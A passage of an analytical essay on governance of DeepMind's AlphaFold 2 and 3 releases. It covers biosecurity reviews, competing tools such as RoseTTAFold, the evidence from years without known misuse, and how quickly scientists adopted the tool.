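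*Nature*, which published the AlphaFold 2 paper, was probably the outside institution with the most influence. Its policy favoured openness. In a June 2024 opinion piece for Undark, *Why AlphaFold 3 Needs to Be Open Source*, the doctoral student Bryce Johnson quotes the journal's requirement that authors make their code promptly available "without undue qualifications". Even if a journal rejects a paper on safety grounds, the company can still put the code online.

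An independent panel would probably have approved the release too. The public archive of experimental structures already included proteins from viruses and other pathogens, and anyone who wanted to use a structure for harm would still have needed a laboratory and the skills to use it. Without independent review, though, the public had to rely on DeepMind's own assurance that the release was safe.

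### Whether governance was late

Judged by DeepMind's own review, governance did not lag. The company started asking about risks before the CASP results were public, then waited seven and a half months before releasing the code, which is enough time for a serious consultation. But DeepMind was also preparing its paper, and nobody had required it to wait, so it is unclear how much of the delay had to do with safety.

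Governments moved more slowly. According to Griffin and colleagues, leading AI companies' voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023 included biosecurity, as did a US executive order that October. The commitments came more than two and a half years after the AlphaFold 2 result and two years after the release. Language models probably did more than AlphaFold to put biosecurity on the agenda. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

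Those dates would show a lag only if AlphaFold 2 needed government measures, and it probably did not. But somebody has to establish that a system is safe enough to do without them, and nobody outside the company could. In May 2024, almost three years after anyone could download AlphaFold 2, Griffin and colleagues wrote that the British and American AI safety institutes and other government bodies were still considering how best to assess biosecurity risks from AI.

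This supports a narrower version of premise 2, the claim that safety measures take longer to build than a jump in capability takes to arrive. The safeguards for AlphaFold 2 may have been adequate from the start, but nobody other than the developer could check this until later.

Collingridge's dilemma fits less well. By 2021 specialists understood fairly well what AlphaFold 2 could do, but they knew less about what other people would build with it. DeepMind's plan to evaluate future advances separately was a reasonable response, but it meant treating those advances as independent of the release. Griffin and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaFold 2 supported progress in tools for designing new proteins. By the time a reviewer assessed such a tool, it would have been too late to reconsider releasing the code that helped its makers.

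### RoseTTAFold and the limits of control

An outside body with the power to block AlphaFold's release might not have achieved much, because David Baker's group at the University of Washington published a similar system, RoseTTAFold, in the same week of July 2021 that DeepMind released its code. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) lists both as accurate predictors trained on the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures. RoseTTAFold was somewhat less accurate than AlphaFold 2, but much more accurate than anything academic groups had entered in the 2020 contest.

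Baker's academic group came close to matching AlphaFold 2 within eight months, even though DeepMind's talk at the CASP meeting had given few details. At the rate of progress in the two years before AlphaFold 2, the other groups would have needed nearly six years to catch up.

The most useful information DeepMind released may have been that the problem could be solved. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi distinguished scientific problems, where nobody knows whether a route to the answer exists, from engineering problems, where experts know what to do but may lack the resources. He thought AlphaFold 2 had made most of the remaining work on protein structure prediction an engineering problem. A developer that announces a result shows its competitors that the problem can be solved, even if it keeps its code secret.

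DeepMind's control over the capability was therefore greatest before 30 November 2020, when hardly anyone knew there was anything to review. By July 2021 it controlled only the most accurate version and the release of a huge database of predictions, which would have been expensive for a university to produce. Both were worth controlling if they were dangerous. But even if DeepMind had released neither, anyone, including people who meant harm, could have downloaded a slightly less accurate program from a university.

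A rule for large AI companies would have missed RoseTTAFold, which came from a university lab. The same problem applies to AI in biology generally, because universities produce the great majority of publicly documented models, according to Epoch AI. A binding review would have to cover hundreds of academic groups, many of which have no lawyers or safety staff.

### The heavier review of AlphaFold 3

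DeepMind handled the next version differently. It launched AlphaFold 3 on 8 May 2024 with Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that develops drugs. The system predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include most drugs. *Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs reveal AI able to predict large swathes* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, in the companies' own tests, AlphaFold 3 correctly predicted 76% of interactions between proteins and small molecules, against 52% for the best earlier software, and 65% of interactions between proteins and DNA, against 28%.

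The same day, Griffin and colleagues published a seven-page account of how DeepMind had assessed the biosecurity risks. One of its safety teams worked with the developers and outside experts to identify possible harms and benefits and estimate how likely and how large each was. An internal council then reviewed the assessment. They concluded that AlphaFold 3 did not materially increase risk compared with other readily available, state-of-the-art structure predictors.

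Jumper told Kahn that the companies had consulted more than 50 experts. Griffin and colleagues give that figure for the whole development of AlphaFold, so it probably includes the 30 or more people DeepMind consulted before releasing AlphaFold 2 in 2021. If so, the later work may have added only about 20, fewer than were consulted for AlphaFold 2.

AlphaFold can be a large scientific advance without materially increasing risk if accurate structures are not what a would-be attacker lacks. Jumper put the conclusion slightly differently, telling Kahn that the potential benefits far outweighed the marginal risk. His wording allows for some added risk, whereas Griffin and colleagues found no material increase.

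Griffin and colleagues' comparison with the tools readily available in 2024 has a weakness, because those tools included AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind had itself released. If a developer compares each new system with whatever is already public, every release raises the baseline for the next one, and a series of systems could each add very little risk but together add up to a dangerous change. Detecting that change would also require comparing the newest system with what was available several years earlier, and Griffin and colleagues do not describe such a comparison.

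Their document was a clear improvement on the 2021 process. It came out with the system instead of fourteen months later, had named authors, and identified what DeepMind had compared the system with. But the review was neither independent nor externally binding. Its authors included Jumper and Pushmeet Kohli, two of the senior people behind AlphaFold 3. They did not name the outside experts, report any tests, or say how much extra risk would have counted as material.

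AlphaFold 3 also came with a small technical safeguard. At first, researchers could use it only through a website, the AlphaFold Server, where DeepMind blocked requests involving a small number of viral proteins. Griffin and colleagues called this a trial and wanted to learn how to screen requests without obstructing legitimate work, since more powerful models might need screening. Such screening is possible only while requests pass through the developer's computers. A website also fits Collingridge's advice, because its owner can tighten the rules or close it.

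### Why DeepMind withheld the code

The website annoyed many of the scientists it was meant for because it limited them to ten predictions a day, later 20, and did not let them enter their own drug molecules. *Nature* had published the paper without the code and accepted pseudocode instead, a step-by-step description that a programmer would have to turn into a working program.

Roland Dunbrack, who peer-reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper, asked repeatedly for the code and did not get it, so he could not run the system. According to Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News' *AlphaFold 3 Angst*, he told the journal's editors that publishing without the code would be a mistake, and they did not show him the revised version.

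Dunbrack and nine colleagues protested in an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* (Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues). More than 650 scientists had endorsed it by 16 May, and over 1,000 by the end of the month. The letter is about reproducible science and does not discuss biosecurity. After the first 500 signatures, DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs promised to release the model for academic use within six months.

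The idea that biosecurity explained the missing code came mainly from a comment by Magdalena Skipper, the editor-in-chief of *Nature*. She told Retraction Watch (*Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, 2024) that the journal considers many factors in such decisions, including "the potential implications for biosecurity". She was describing the journal's general approach and did not say that AlphaFold 3 was dangerous.

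The explanation is doubtful because DeepMind itself saw no material increase in risk, which gave it little reason to withhold the code on safety grounds. Open code might have been riskier than what Griffin and colleagues assessed, which was AlphaFold 3 as DeepMind meant to launch it, on a website with some screening. But within about a week of the launch, DeepMind promised to release the model to academics, which would be strange if it thought the model was dangerous.

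DeepMind also gave a different, commercial reason at the time. Undark recounts that Kohli told a *Nature* reporter the company wanted scientists to have access without "compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". The restrictions fit that aim, because a ban on commercial use and on new drug molecules protects a drug company's advantage but does little to stop a malicious user who is content with the molecules on the list. The limit on molecules could also have had some safety value, since many poisons work by binding to proteins, but DeepMind did not defend it on those grounds.

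In September 2023 DeepMind published the code for AlphaMissense, a model that helps researchers understand rare genetic diseases, but said it withheld parts of the model to "prevent use in potentially unsafe applications". Its responsible AI team and an unnamed outside biosafety expert had assessed that decision. Johnson argued that DeepMind could have done the same with AlphaFold 3 if biosecurity had been its concern.

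The commercial motive is legitimate. Such research is expensive, and even the Stanford geneticist Anshul Kundaje, who called the *Nature* paper an advertisement, accepted that companies have no obligation to share their code. He objected that the journal had excused a company from the usual standards. But a restriction meant to protect profits is a poor substitute for a safety measure, because the company will drop it when it is no longer profitable and may keep it when it serves no public purpose. The staged release of AlphaFold 3 is therefore weak evidence that governance had caught up since 2021, and the written assessment and the screening trial are better evidence.

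### What the restrictions achieved

As promised, DeepMind released the code and weights for academic use, which Isomorphic Labs' *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life’s molecules* (2024) records in an update dated 11 November. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and the code cannot make useful predictions without them. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024), only non-commercial organisations such as universities, research institutes and government bodies may use them.

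Anyone can download the code, but researchers have to apply for the weights. Google DeepMind grants access at its "sole discretion", aims to reply within two or three working days and forbids people from using weights they got from anyone else. It therefore has a list of the people it gave the model to, which it never had for AlphaFold 2. A reply within three days probably leaves time to check little more than whether an applicant works at a university.

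AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia University began to reproduce AlphaFold 3 from the pseudocode in 2024, without waiting for permission. By February 2026, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’*, models based on AlphaFold 3 had come close to matching its performance. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released one of these models, Boltz-2, as open source in 2025. It can also predict how strongly a potential drug will bind to a protein.

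DeepMind's lead over public tools has been short each time. According to *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, DeepMind's 2018 talks on the first AlphaFold were detailed enough for many groups to reproduce the results right away. Other groups came close to AlphaFold 2 in less than eight months and to AlphaFold 3 in less than two years. Leads this short do not provide lasting control, but they can help if somebody uses the time to prepare, for example by improving the checks that companies make before they manufacture DNA.

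A company that keeps its methods secret may keep its lead for longer. Isomorphic Labs announced a more powerful drug-design system, IsoDDE, in February 2026 and does not plan to reveal how it works. AlQuraishi judged it a major advance but said that outsiders know none of the details. Gabriele Corso, one of the developers of Boltz-2, expects open models to match it and then pass it. Secrecy also hurts safety, because outside researchers cannot look for dangers in a system they have never used. AlQuraishi pointed out in 2024 that many people had studied how AlphaFold 2 succeeds and fails once they had the model, and that nobody could do the same with AlphaFold 3 until DeepMind released the weights or someone reproduced it.

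### How AlphaFold compares with other biology models

AlphaFold 2 may have had less review than an ideal system would provide, but it had more than most of its successors. Epoch AI examined 1,196 biology models released since September 2024 and found documented risk assessments for only 2.5%, or about 30. Of these, 60% were large general-purpose language models, and about a dozen were specialised biology models. Epoch AI counts consulting biosecurity experts as a risk assessment, so DeepMind's consultations in 2020 and 2021 would qualify.

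Safeguards were almost as rare. Among models other than the leading language models, 1.4% had any. The exceptions include prominent models such as Evo 2, a genome model whose developers left certain viral sequences out of its training data.

These figures are probably too low. Epoch AI relied on papers that introduce models, and an AI system extracted most of the information. Epoch AI could have missed developers that described their consultation elsewhere, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold 2. Many of the models may also be harmless enough to need no formal assessment. Still, the figures suggest that DeepMind's example did not become normal practice in the field. By contrast, the leading developers of language models now assess them for biological risks before release as standard practice, even though they started later.

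### DeepMind's practice in 2026

Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience*, published on 16 July 2026, says that models like Gemini, its general-purpose system, now go through threat modelling, evaluations, mitigations and monitoring. Threat modelling means working out who might try to misuse a model and what currently prevents them. AI News' *Examining Google DeepMind AI bioresilience push* (2026) adds that the company uses expert testers and randomised controlled trials to find out whether Gemini would help such people overcome those obstacles.

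This differs considerably from 2020, when DeepMind asked experts what they thought AlphaFold 2 would make easier. A randomised trial can measure a model's effect by comparing people who have it with people who do not. But DeepMind described the process for Gemini and similar models, and did not say that its specialised biology tools go through all of it.

The company gives trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity organisations access to some of its newest systems. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* reports that the company's safety framework treats these as "low-risk" restricted releases, not public deployments. DeepMind also said it had formed more than 15 partnerships in the previous year to prevent misuse and respond to outbreaks. AI News lists Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory among the partners.

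Some of its plans concern a later obstacle, the manufacture of DNA. Companies that make DNA to order compare each request with lists of known pathogens and toxins. AI can now help design a sequence that works like a dangerous one but looks different enough to pass this check. DeepMind said in July that it was adapting its watermarking technology so that manufacturers could recognise sequences made with AI, and *SynthID Bio* (Kohli, Stutz and colleagues, 2026) introduced a family of such methods on 30 September. A watermark helps only if the maker of the design tool adds one, so this approach would not catch someone who used an open model without watermarking.

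DeepMind has also asked for rules that would bind it and others. It supports a federal safety framework for the most advanced AI and a US bill that would require DNA orders to be screened. When DeepMind announced its programme, five years after the release of AlphaFold 2, Congress had passed none of the bills the company backed.

Helen King, DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, told Axios that the company would not launch a model that reached a "critical capability level" without suitable safeguards. She said that no model had reached that level, and cited evaluations that Google runs during development. This commitment goes further than anything DeepMind published about AlphaFold 2, but the company still runs the tests and decides whether to release a model. A few days earlier its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had proposed a standards body for frontier AI, funded by the industry,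 staffed by technical experts and overseen by the US government.

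## What the absence of known misuse shows

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 without independent review, and more than five years later nobody has publicly reported any harm from it. This suggests that the missing review made little difference, but only if somebody would have noticed any harm and a dangerous tool would probably have caused some within that time.

### Statements that no misuse is known

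DeepMind made the most direct statement about misuse in September 2022, when Kavukcuoglu and colleagues wrote that they were "not aware of any misuse or harm related to AlphaFold". By then, people in more than 190 countries had used the database and the code. DeepMind said it was still paying close attention but did not explain what it was watching.

The clearest statement from outside the company is in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, November 2023), which reported that there were no publicly recorded attempts to use such tools to make biological weapons or cause other harm. Its definition of a design tool was broad enough to include AlphaFold 2.

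In May 2024, Griffin and colleagues wrote that they knew of no credible report of anyone using, or trying to use, an AI design model to make a more harmful pathogen or toxin. But they argued in the same document that AlphaFold is not a design tool, so their statement, read literally, does not cover it. They also cited Moulange and colleagues in support, so the two groups' statements are not fully independent.

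Google DeepMind's July 2026 announcement of its bioresilience programme described the company's efforts to prevent misuse but did not repeat the assurance. The announcement was mostly about newer systems, so the omission does not suggest that anything had changed.

The most recent official overview is the US Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated on 16 November. The only possible misuse it describes was reported by Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, described five cases in which scientists had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic did not assert that any of the scientists intended harm.

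Anthropic does not mention AlphaFold in these cases. But two of them involved redesigning toxins or optimising their properties on a computer, and researchers who do this kind of work often predict structures. The people involved could have used AlphaFold 2 or a similar program without anyone thinking it worth recording.

### Who would notice

Anyone can run AlphaFold 2 on their own computer, and DeepMind receives no record of what they do with it. In the public database, someone looking up a viral protein to cause harm behaves just like someone working on a vaccine.

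DeepMind monitors how people use AlphaFold. Griffin and colleagues list some of the results, including research on cholera, tuberculosis and malaria. Scientists publish such work, whereas someone planning an attack would keep quiet, so this kind of monitoring is much better at finding benefits than misuse.

The same problem affects any AI model that people can download. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* reports Bengio and colleagues' finding that misuse of such models is especially hard to prevent and trace.

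Anthropic could find its five cases because it runs Claude on computers it controls. One investigation began in May 2026, when an automatic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research could have led to better vaccines but also to a more dangerous virus. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists and concealed their location and the content of their requests. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

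Even with access to the conversations, Anthropic often could not tell what the researchers were trying to achieve. It also examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its own platform to develop biological weapons. If that is right, until September 2026 the public would have heard nothing from companies whether or not such misuse was happening. Their silence during most of AlphaFold 2's history is very weak evidence that no such misuse occurred.

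Other organisations have only partial information about how biological tools are used. Developers of general AI systems are not in a position to monitor the wider range of these tools, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), which draws on experts from the industry group's member companies. A DNA manufacturer sees which sequence a customer orders, but not which software helped the customer choose it.

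Health authorities might notice an outbreak, but the experts whose discussion is summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) thought monitoring had not kept up with the technology. BioWatch, a US programme for detecting the release of biological agents in cities, has struggled with false alarms, often set off by natural microbes. Anthropic points out that if a virus already circulates naturally, a deliberate release would be hard to tell apart from an ordinary outbreak.

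Investigators would also have to find the culprit, a task that *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) covers in a separate chapter. They would then have to work out whether AlphaFold 2 had helped, perhaps from a computer the culprit had already wiped.

A biological attack that killed thousands of people would probably become known, even if nobody connected it with AlphaFold. Failed attempts and secret preparations are much easier to miss. Moulange and colleagues expected misuse to come first from well-resourced and technically competent groups, such as state weapons programmes. These groups are also the best able to hide it. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet programme that employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research, so they could not have reported what the programme was for.

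Independent reviewers in 2021 could have asked DeepMind how anyone would detect misuse after the release. Without such a review, nobody outside the company could insist on an answer, which is one drawback whether or not any harm occurred.

### How much five quiet years can show

Suppose for now that any attack in which AlphaFold 2 played a part would become public. If the chance of such an attack is *p* each year, and each year is independent of the others, then

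chance of five quiet years = (1 − *p*)⁵

| Yearly chance of a known attack | Chance of five quiet years |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 97.5% |
| 2% | 90.4% |
| 20% | 32.8% |
| 45% | 5.0% |

Statisticians commonly reject a hypothesis at 95% confidence if it gave the observed result less than a 5% chance. By this standard, five years with no known attack that AlphaFold 2 contributed to rule out only a yearly chance of such an attack above about 45%. This result is very weak, because hardly anyone would have expected one almost every other year.

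A *likelihood ratio* makes better use of the evidence. It compares how probable the observed result was under two hypotheses:

likelihood ratio = chance of the result if A is true ÷ chance of the result if B is true

The chance of going five years without a known attack is 97.5% if the yearly chance of one is 0.5%, and 90.4% if the yearly chance is 2%. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would multiply their odds of 1 to 1 by the ratio of these probabilities, about 1.08. They would then think the lower rate 52% likely and the higher rate 48% likely, so five years without a known attack would have told them very little about which is right.

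The difference between A and B matters, though. Under B, at 2% a year, the chance of at least one attack in five years is nearly 10%, and most people would want an independent body to review a release with that risk. Under A, at 0.5% a year, the chance is about 2.5%. Expected harm is roughly four times as large under B, yet it would take about 72 quiet years for the evidence to favour A by even 3 to 1.

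The evidence is stronger against a more alarming hypothesis. If B is a yearly chance of 20%, the ratio is 97.5 ÷ 32.8, or about 3 to 1, and even odds become 75 to 25 against B. Anyone who predicted in 2021 that AlphaFold 2 would soon lead to an attack should be noticeably less confident now.

These figures assume that every attack becomes known. If the public learns of only one in ten, a 20% yearly chance of an attack means a 2% chance of a known one, and a 0.5% chance means a 0.05% chance. The likelihood ratio then falls from about 3 to about 1.1. The strength of the evidence therefore depends as much on how well anyone was watching for attacks as on how many years have passed.

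Biological attacks are also rare for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Griffin and colleagues write that the intentional development and use of biological weapons has been extremely rare since an international treaty banning them took effect in 1975. If the yearly chance of an attack had been 0.1% before AlphaFold 2 and the tool had doubled it, the chance of five years without an attack would have fallen only from 99.5% to 99%. Five years without an attack would therefore be very weak evidence that the tool had not doubled the risk.

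### The distance between a structure and a weapon

Better evidence is that AlphaFold 2 only predicts a protein's shape. According to Griffin and colleagues, a biologist typically uses that prediction to find the important parts of the protein, such as the site where an enzyme catalyzes a reaction, and then plans experiments around them. The prediction can suggest which experiments to try, but somebody still has to do them.

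A committee of the US National Academies examined this gap in 2025 and described biological engineering as a repeated cycle of designing, building, testing and learning. AI helps most with ideas and designs, and it can also help researchers learn from their data, but it does not necessarily make building or testing easier. Unlike a deepfake, which can do damage as soon as a computer has generated it, a biological threat becomes real only when someone physically produces the agent.

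The committee also pointed to a shortage of data. Scientists had no archive, comparable to the one used to train AlphaFold 2, that linked the genetic sequences of pathogens to how easily they spread or how ill they make people, so AI models predicted both poorly. Knowing the shape of one viral protein is not enough to predict these traits, because they depend on many interactions between the virus and its host.

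The committee found that existing tools could design simple harmful molecules such as toxins, although any damage would probably be local and would not cause an epidemic. It also found that no available tool could design a virus from scratch. In August 2026, a Stanford team reported that it had used generative AI to design a synthetic virus (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). The committee's judgement about virus design had gone out of date in less than a year and a half. Its point about production still applies, because a design has to be made and tested before anyone knows whether it works.

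Laboratory results support this. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* describes tests of AI-redesigned proteins in which simple proteins often still worked but enzymes did not. In a separate study, novices with help from language models did not perform hands-on tasks significantly better than those using ordinary internet resources. AlphaFold 2 would probably have helped a novice even less, because it cannot explain a procedure or suggest what went wrong, as a language model can.

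AlphaFold could be more useful to a trained scientist. Moulange and colleagues argue that accurate predictions reduce the time, money and expertise needed for experiments, and so could make a weapon easier to develop. This is plausible, since drug researchers value AlphaFold 2 for the same reason. But Moulange and colleagues also write that making and delivering a harmful agent is still very difficult technically. They mention speculation that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo might have succeeded in turning anthrax into a weapon if a language model had helped its scientists solve their laboratory problems. Predicting a protein's shape would not have provided that kind of help.

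Griffin and colleagues report that some practitioners think existing toxins would be a much more practical route for an attacker than designing something with AI. DeepMind has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning does not depend on trusting the company. If easier routes exist and few people take them, a lack of protein structures is probably not what is holding attackers back.

This evidence about what the tool can do is a much stronger reason to doubt a high risk than the years without a known attack. Suppose it convinces someone that the 20% hypothesis has only a 2% chance of being right, and that otherwise the yearly risk is 0.5%. Five years without a known attack would reduce that 2% to about 0.7%, but this person would already have been 98% confident that the hypothesis was wrong.

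An explanation for the absence of known misuse also shows what would have to change for the danger to grow. The National Academies committee thought that automated laboratories could make building and testing easier, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that AI agents may reduce the skill needed to operate biological tools. Experts at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting cautioned against assuming that today's obstacles will last. Someone who relied only on the absence of attacks would have no reason to reconsider the risk until an attack happened.

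### Good outcomes and good decisions

Even if AlphaFold 2 was as safe as the evidence suggests, releasing it without independent review could have been a bad decision, because whether a decision is good depends on what people knew, or could have found out, when they made it.

Suppose two laboratories each build a new biological tool without knowing what it could do if misused. On the available evidence, each tool has a 10% chance of leading to an attack that kills 1,000 people. Both laboratories release their tools without independent review. One tool proves harmless, and the other leads to such an attack.

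The laboratories made the same choice with equally good information, so neither decision was better. The lucky laboratory can truthfully say that skipping the review caused no harm, but the unlucky one could have said the same until the day of the attack.

To judge the decision, one has to compare the expected benefit of a review with its cost:

expected benefit = chance of the harm × chance that a review would prevent it × size of the harm

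If a review would prevent half of such attacks, it would save an expected 10% × 50% × 1,000, or 50 lives, for each laboratory. The review is worth doing if its delay and expense would do less harm than the loss of those lives. The harmless outcome at one laboratory does not change this calculation.

Delaying the release of a scientific tool can do substantial harm. Griffin and colleagues report that an Oxford team used AlphaFold to help work out the full structure of a malaria parasite protein that is a promising vaccine target. Malaria kills about 610,000 people a year, so holding back a tool that brings a vaccine closer could also lead to deaths. But an independent review could have taken place while DeepMind was preparing its paper, and might not have delayed the release.

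A general rule also has to work for more than one laboratory. If ten laboratories each released a tool like these without review, and each release had an independent 10% chance of leading to an attack, the chance of at least one attack would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Someone who saw only the first few harmless releases could easily conclude that reviews were a waste of time.

DeepMind's defenders can fairly reply that the experts DeepMind consulted had pointed to practical barriers to misuse before AlphaFold 2 was released. The National Academies committee later identified similar barriers for AI biology tools in general. If people predict for a sound reason that a tool will be harmless, and it is, the outcome is not merely luck.

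This reply largely succeeds in defending the decision to release AlphaFold 2. The five years without known misuse add little support, because even if the experts had been wrong and the yearly risk of an attack was 2%, there was a 90% chance of no attack by now. The committee's agreement about physical barriers is better support, although the committee assessed a whole class of tools and published its report almost four years after the release.

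The reply works less well as a defence of doing without independent review. It shows that one developer made a sound judgement about one tool after asking for advice, so it cannot defend a laboratory that consults nobody. It also does not show how often developers get such judgements right, or what would happen if a company had stronger commercial reasons to ignore a warning.

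## The delay between a capability and its effects

The quiet years could also mean that AlphaFold 2 has not had time to change much, for good or ill. A capability exists as soon as a system works, but its effects come only after people have learned to use the system and made something with it, which can take decades. If the delay is usually that long, institutions have time to respond even to an advance that nobody expected.

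### The argument that adoption is slow

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They separate the invention of AI methods from innovation, which turns methods into products. They also distinguish adoption, a person's or firm's decision to use a product, from diffusion, the wider social process through which use spreads.

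Narayanan and Kapoor accept that methods can improve suddenly, but they think benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, which takes time however good a method is. Electricity hardly showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working practices to benefit from it. AI use can also look more extensive than it is. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

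Adoption tends to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The medical software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had partly relied on diagnoses doctors had already made. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, and medical device regulators can require caution.

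Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should mostly regulate how people use AI, and worry less about how fast the methods improve. They admit that this would be harder if people adopted a system so quickly that regulators could not intervene in time. In 2025 they had seen no example of adoption that fast in any consequential task.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restated the position in November while announcing a new research organisation. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace more than AI capabilities do. But they also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to become more resilient to AI's dangers. They treat the delay as something people can change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials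 still take years, so they ask how to speed up testing too.

### How quickly scientists took up AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 is a convenient test of this argument because it had a clear release date and scientists usually cite the tools they use. In *AI in Science*, a study for the Innovation Growth Lab, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) analysed about 5 million academic papers, clinical articles, patents and protein structures.

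The citation analysis started from three papers, which describe AlphaFold 2, its extension to protein complexes, and the public database. It covered papers that cite any of the three directly and papers linked to them through a chain of citations. It also distinguished citing papers that used AlphaFold 2 as a method from those that only mentioned it as background.

To measure the effect of AlphaFold 2, the study compared research that used it with ordinary structural biology and with other recent advances in the field, some of which used AI. It matched researchers who had similar careers before taking up a new tool, to avoid simply comparing successful scientists with less successful ones.

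Nearly 41,000 papers cited AlphaFold 2 directly, and about 68% of those used it as a method. The count of indirectly linked papers is less reliable. The body of the study gives 640,000, while its summary gives 550,000 for direct and indirect links together, and a paper can be indirectly linked without using AlphaFold 2. The number of new papers building on AlphaFold 2 was still growing in 2024, when the number building on the other advances levelled off.

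| Outcome | Difference from ordinary structural biology |
|---|---|
| Experimental protein structures submitted | 45% to 49% more |
| Papers published | 2.5% more for researchers, 5.1% more for laboratories |
| Citations per paper | 28.9% more |
| Chance of citation in a patent | 22.6% to 34.2% higher |
| Chance that a clinical article cites the paper | About twice as high |

The rise in experimental structures is the most interesting result, because one might have expected predictions to replace experiments. Researchers who used AlphaFold 2 also tended to study less familiar proteins, although the structures they obtained were less sharp. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson suggest that a good prediction makes starting work on an unfamiliar protein less risky.

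The study cannot prove that AlphaFold 2 caused these differences, as its authors acknowledge. Well-funded laboratories may have adopted it sooner and would have done well anyway. The method also probably overstates use of the tool, because it assumes that a researcher who has cited AlphaFold 2 remains influenced by it. An earlier analysis cited in the study found that adopters gained 8% more citations but did not publish more papers.

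Even with these reservations, scientists took up AlphaFold 2 quickly because the usual obstacles were missing. The predictions were free, and biologists did not need a regulator's permission or a new laboratory to use them. They could also often catch a mistake in the next experiment, whereas a hospital that relies on a faulty sepsis alarm may not discover the fault until a patient is seriously ill.

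Effects outside research have come more slowly. By March 2025, more than three and a half years after the release, the study had found 267 clinical articles and 607 patents directly linked to AlphaFold 2. Only 9.4% of the papers that cited it directly were about disease, compared with about 24% in structural biology generally. Some commercial work is secret, so these figures miss part of the effect. They still fit Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that benefits to society take much longer to arrive than technical advances. Their claim that adoption is also slow fits less well when a tool is free and its users don't need approval.

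### What a later release would have cost

Even when a tool's benefits arrive slowly, a short delay before its release may push back everything that follows. Such a delay can seem almost harmless because few people would have used the tool in the first months.

Suppose the number of new papers citing AlphaFold 2 each month had risen in a straight line from zero. The total after *t* months would then be proportional to *t*². From the release in July 2021 to March 2025, roughly where the study's counts end, is 44 months. A six-month delay would have left 38:

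share of papers missing by March 2025 = 1 − (38 ÷ 44)² ≈ 25%

That is about 10,000 of the 41,000 papers. The first six months of use would account for (6 ÷ 44)² of the total, which is less than 2%, or fewer than 800 papers.

Most of the 10,000 papers would probably still have existed in some form, and others would have appeared later, since researchers who used AlphaFold 2 published only 2.5% more than other researchers. Biologists could also have used RoseTTAFold, from David Baker's group, though they would have lacked DeepMind's huge database.

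How much a delay in getting a protein's structure harms patients depends on what holds up new treatments. If a drug project cannot begin until researchers have the structure, a six-month wait for it delays the drug by six months, however long the trials take. But if promising drugs are already waiting for trials, another candidate could join them six months later and still reach patients at about the same time.

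A six-month delay would therefore have had a real cost, though a much smaller one than the number of papers suggests.

### The design tools that followed

The same delay could apply to hazards. AlphaFold 2 might do little harm itself but lead, years later, to tools that are more dangerous.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a series of increasingly difficult achievements. Predicting a protein's structure is near the beginning, designing a new protein is harder, and generating a whole genome is harder still. To be dangerous, a working artificial virus would also have to spread well and make people ill.

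AlphaFold 2's closest successors design proteins. RFdiffusion, from Baker's group, generates proteins to a specification, such as binding to a chosen target. The group built it by retraining RoseTTAFold, and used AlphaFold 2 to check which designs were likely to fold as intended. DeepMind trained its own design tool, AlphaProteo, partly on structures that AlphaFold had predicted. Chan and colleagues report that AlphaProteo's proteins bound to seven targets 3 to 300 times more strongly than proteins from earlier methods.

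DeepMind could have trained AlphaProteo without releasing AlphaFold 2's code. Baker's group had RoseTTAFold by the time DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, so it could probably have built RFdiffusion without that release, although checking the designs would have been harder.

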